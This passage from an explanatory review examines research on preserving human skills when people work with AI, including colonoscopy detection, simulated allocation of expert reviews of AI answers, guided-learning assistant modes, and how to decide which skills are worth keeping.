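Some medical studies cover longer periods, but their results are mixed. Doctors at the Japanese hospital and the Polish clinics all kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, but detection in those colonoscopies fell only in Poland. Neither study compared different amounts of practice, so they can't show how much is enough. Scheduled practice is a sensible precaution, but these studies don't establish that it preserves skill.

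Turning the AI off so that doctors can practise can also harm patients. In one of the trials described earlier, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 14 percentage points. If a hospital with similar results turned the AI off for 100 patients, doctors would find no adenomas in about 14 patients in whom they would have found at least one with the AI. Practising on recordings would avoid this harm, just as flight simulators let pilots practise without endangering passengers. Recordings can't train doctors to steer the camera, but doctors still do that themselves when they use the AI.

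### Choosing what people review

If experts have time to check only a few of an AI's answers, their employer can choose the checks that teach the most. Heydari simulated an organisation that handles four cases at a time. Each case passes through three stages, such as a technical assessment and a legal check, and succeeds only if all three are right. Each stage has its own AI and specialist, but the organisation has time to review only one stage of one case in each round.

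At the start, every AI is wrong 40% of the time, and a specialist who reviews a wrong answer corrects it 40% of the time. A review completes an extra case only if it corrects an error and the other two stages are right. The chance of this is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058

Each review uses up the equivalent of 0.083 completed cases, so the first reviews produce a net loss. They are worthwhile only because a review sometimes improves the specialist's skill, and a successful correction usually improves the AI.

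Over 30 rounds, the best policy completed the equivalent of 29.2 cases after costs, compared with 26.3 when reviews went to stages at random and 26.6 under the best schedule fixed in advance. A simple rule did almost exactly as well. It sends the review to the stage with the least accurate AI and breaks ties in favour of the most capable specialist.

Heydari's simulation is not evidence that the rule preserves human skill, because the simulated specialists never forget anything. Most of the rule's advantage over a fixed schedule comes from improving the AIs, and it almost disappeared when Heydari stopped them from learning. The rule also ends all reviews once the AIs are as good as they can get, which is when real specialists would begin to lose skill. By favouring the most capable specialist, it could leave beginners with little practice.

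The idea could still work if the goal were to build knowledge that the AI lacks. Heydari gives another example in which two ways of learning leave people equally accurate without AI, at 68%, but able to catch different AI errors. An employer could therefore assign people the kinds of cases that the AI tends to get wrong, and guarantee beginners a share of them. A trial would be needed to show whether people gained this knowledge and kept it.

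### Assistants that help people learn

Liu and colleagues argue that today's AI systems are short-sighted collaborators. A good mentor sometimes withholds an answer so that a student can learn, but chatbots try to give complete answers immediately and refuse only for safety reasons. They want developers to train AI to build people's long-term competence as well as finish the task.

Some products already offer this as an option. Google's Gemini has a Guided Learning mode and OpenAI's ChatGPT has a study mode, both meant to guide users towards an answer. The guided mode in Su and colleagues' assistant used instructions that trigger Google's mode. People sent about 80% of their messages to the guided mode, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the mode that could write for them ever used it. This is more encouraging than the Tennessee trial, in which students seldom used their tutor. But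 the guided mode stayed on until people switched it off, so the result may mainly show that people keep the default setting. If so, companies could get more people to use guided modes by making them the default than by offering them as an option.

Assistants can also teach while giving advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that predicted what a person would choose and explained why its own choice was better. People learned more from this than from ordinary explanations, and their decisions were just as accurate. They learned about as much when the AI predicted their choice as when they entered it themselves, so entering it may not always be necessary. But like the personalised advice described earlier, this requires the AI to predict people's judgements well.

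AI tools can also give the explanation without the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found that this can lead to better decisions and more learning, but measured the learning only immediately afterwards. The guided tutor in the Turkish trial prevented a loss in exam performance, but that result is also short-term, because students took the exam in the same session.

*Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes an assistant that asked writers questions and refused to write for them. After it was gone, the writers rated their tendency to recall its way of asking questions, or to ask themselves similar ones, at an average of 4.87 out of 7. That might be the start of a useful habit, but self-reports are weak evidence, since the news readers described earlier judged their own learning poorly. A habit learned from the same assistant could also make people think alike, as the strategies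 in Kumar and colleagues' experiment seemed to do. None of these tests shows that an assistant preserved anyone's skill for months.

### Why some skills may not be worth keeping

All these remedies take time or effort, and some skills don't justify it. Few adults need to do long division by hand. If a calculator breaks, another is usually within reach, and someone who has forgotten the method can look it up. Adults who practise it could use that time to learn something more useful.

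The case for keeping a skill also gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 of an AI's answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 8 | 112 |
| 99% | 6 | about 10 | about −4 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but introduces slightly more errors than they correct when the AI is right 99% of the time. Even a reviewer who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to read 167 cases to correct one error. Professional Go players are already in this position with their programs.

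However, averages can hide the cases where human review is most useful. Suppose all 10 of the better AI's errors fall among 20 patients with an unfamiliar disease. A doctor who recognises those patients and reviews only their cases would correct about 6 errors and introduce almost none. The valuable skill is then recognising when the AI is likely to be wrong, and doctors may need to know ordinary cases well to notice an unusual one.

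Software outages are another reason to keep a skill, and a stronger one in some kinds of work than in others. If software is unavailable 1% of the time and people working without it are 10 percentage points less accurate than they used to be, average accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A hospital can often postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is back. Keeping the skill matters more in flying, because a pilot can't postpone a landing and a single failure could kill everyone on board.

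It is harder to assess whether people need to be able to do a task in order to check the AI's work on it, because checking and doing may be different skills. Heydari notes that people who hand over a task may get worse at doing it but better at supervising it. Su and colleagues found no sign that people who had written their own essays were better at spotting errors than those who had used a chatbot, but Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that being good at a task helps people know when to overrule an AI. An employer can test this by hiding errors in the AI's work and seeing who finds them. If people find the errors when they are paid to try but miss them in ordinary work, they need a stronger incentive to check rather than more training.

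### Choosing what to keep

Heydari argues that a skill is most worth preserving when it is expensive to relearn, hard to replace, or especially useful when the AI fails or conditions change. Three examples show how different the answers can be:

| | Long division | Flying by hand | Finding polyps without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the work wait if the machine fails? | Usually | No | Often |
| Who or what could take over? | Another calculator | The other pilot, who may also be out of practice | A colleague who has kept the skill |
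| Is there time to relearn it when needed? | Usually | No | Unknown |
| Does it help to catch the machine's errors? | A little, though a rough estimate is quicker | Yes | Yes, when the software misses a polyp |

An organisation has to decide how many people should keep a skill. A few experts may be enough for unusual cases that arrive one at a time, like the second readers in the confirmation tree, but they can't cover for everyone during an outage that affects a whole hospital. Experts who all learned from the same AI may also miss the same cases, so the organisation should test how many errors each one catches and whether they catch different ones.

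Newcomers may lose more than experienced staff when they hand a task to AI, because doing the task may be how they would have learned something else. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill. An experienced accountant who stops checking routine entries may lose only the skill of checking them, but a trainee who never checks them may not learn what normal accounts look like, and so may not notice when the AI produces strange ones. A firm could therefore let senior staff give up a task while still requiring trainees to do it by hand for their first year.
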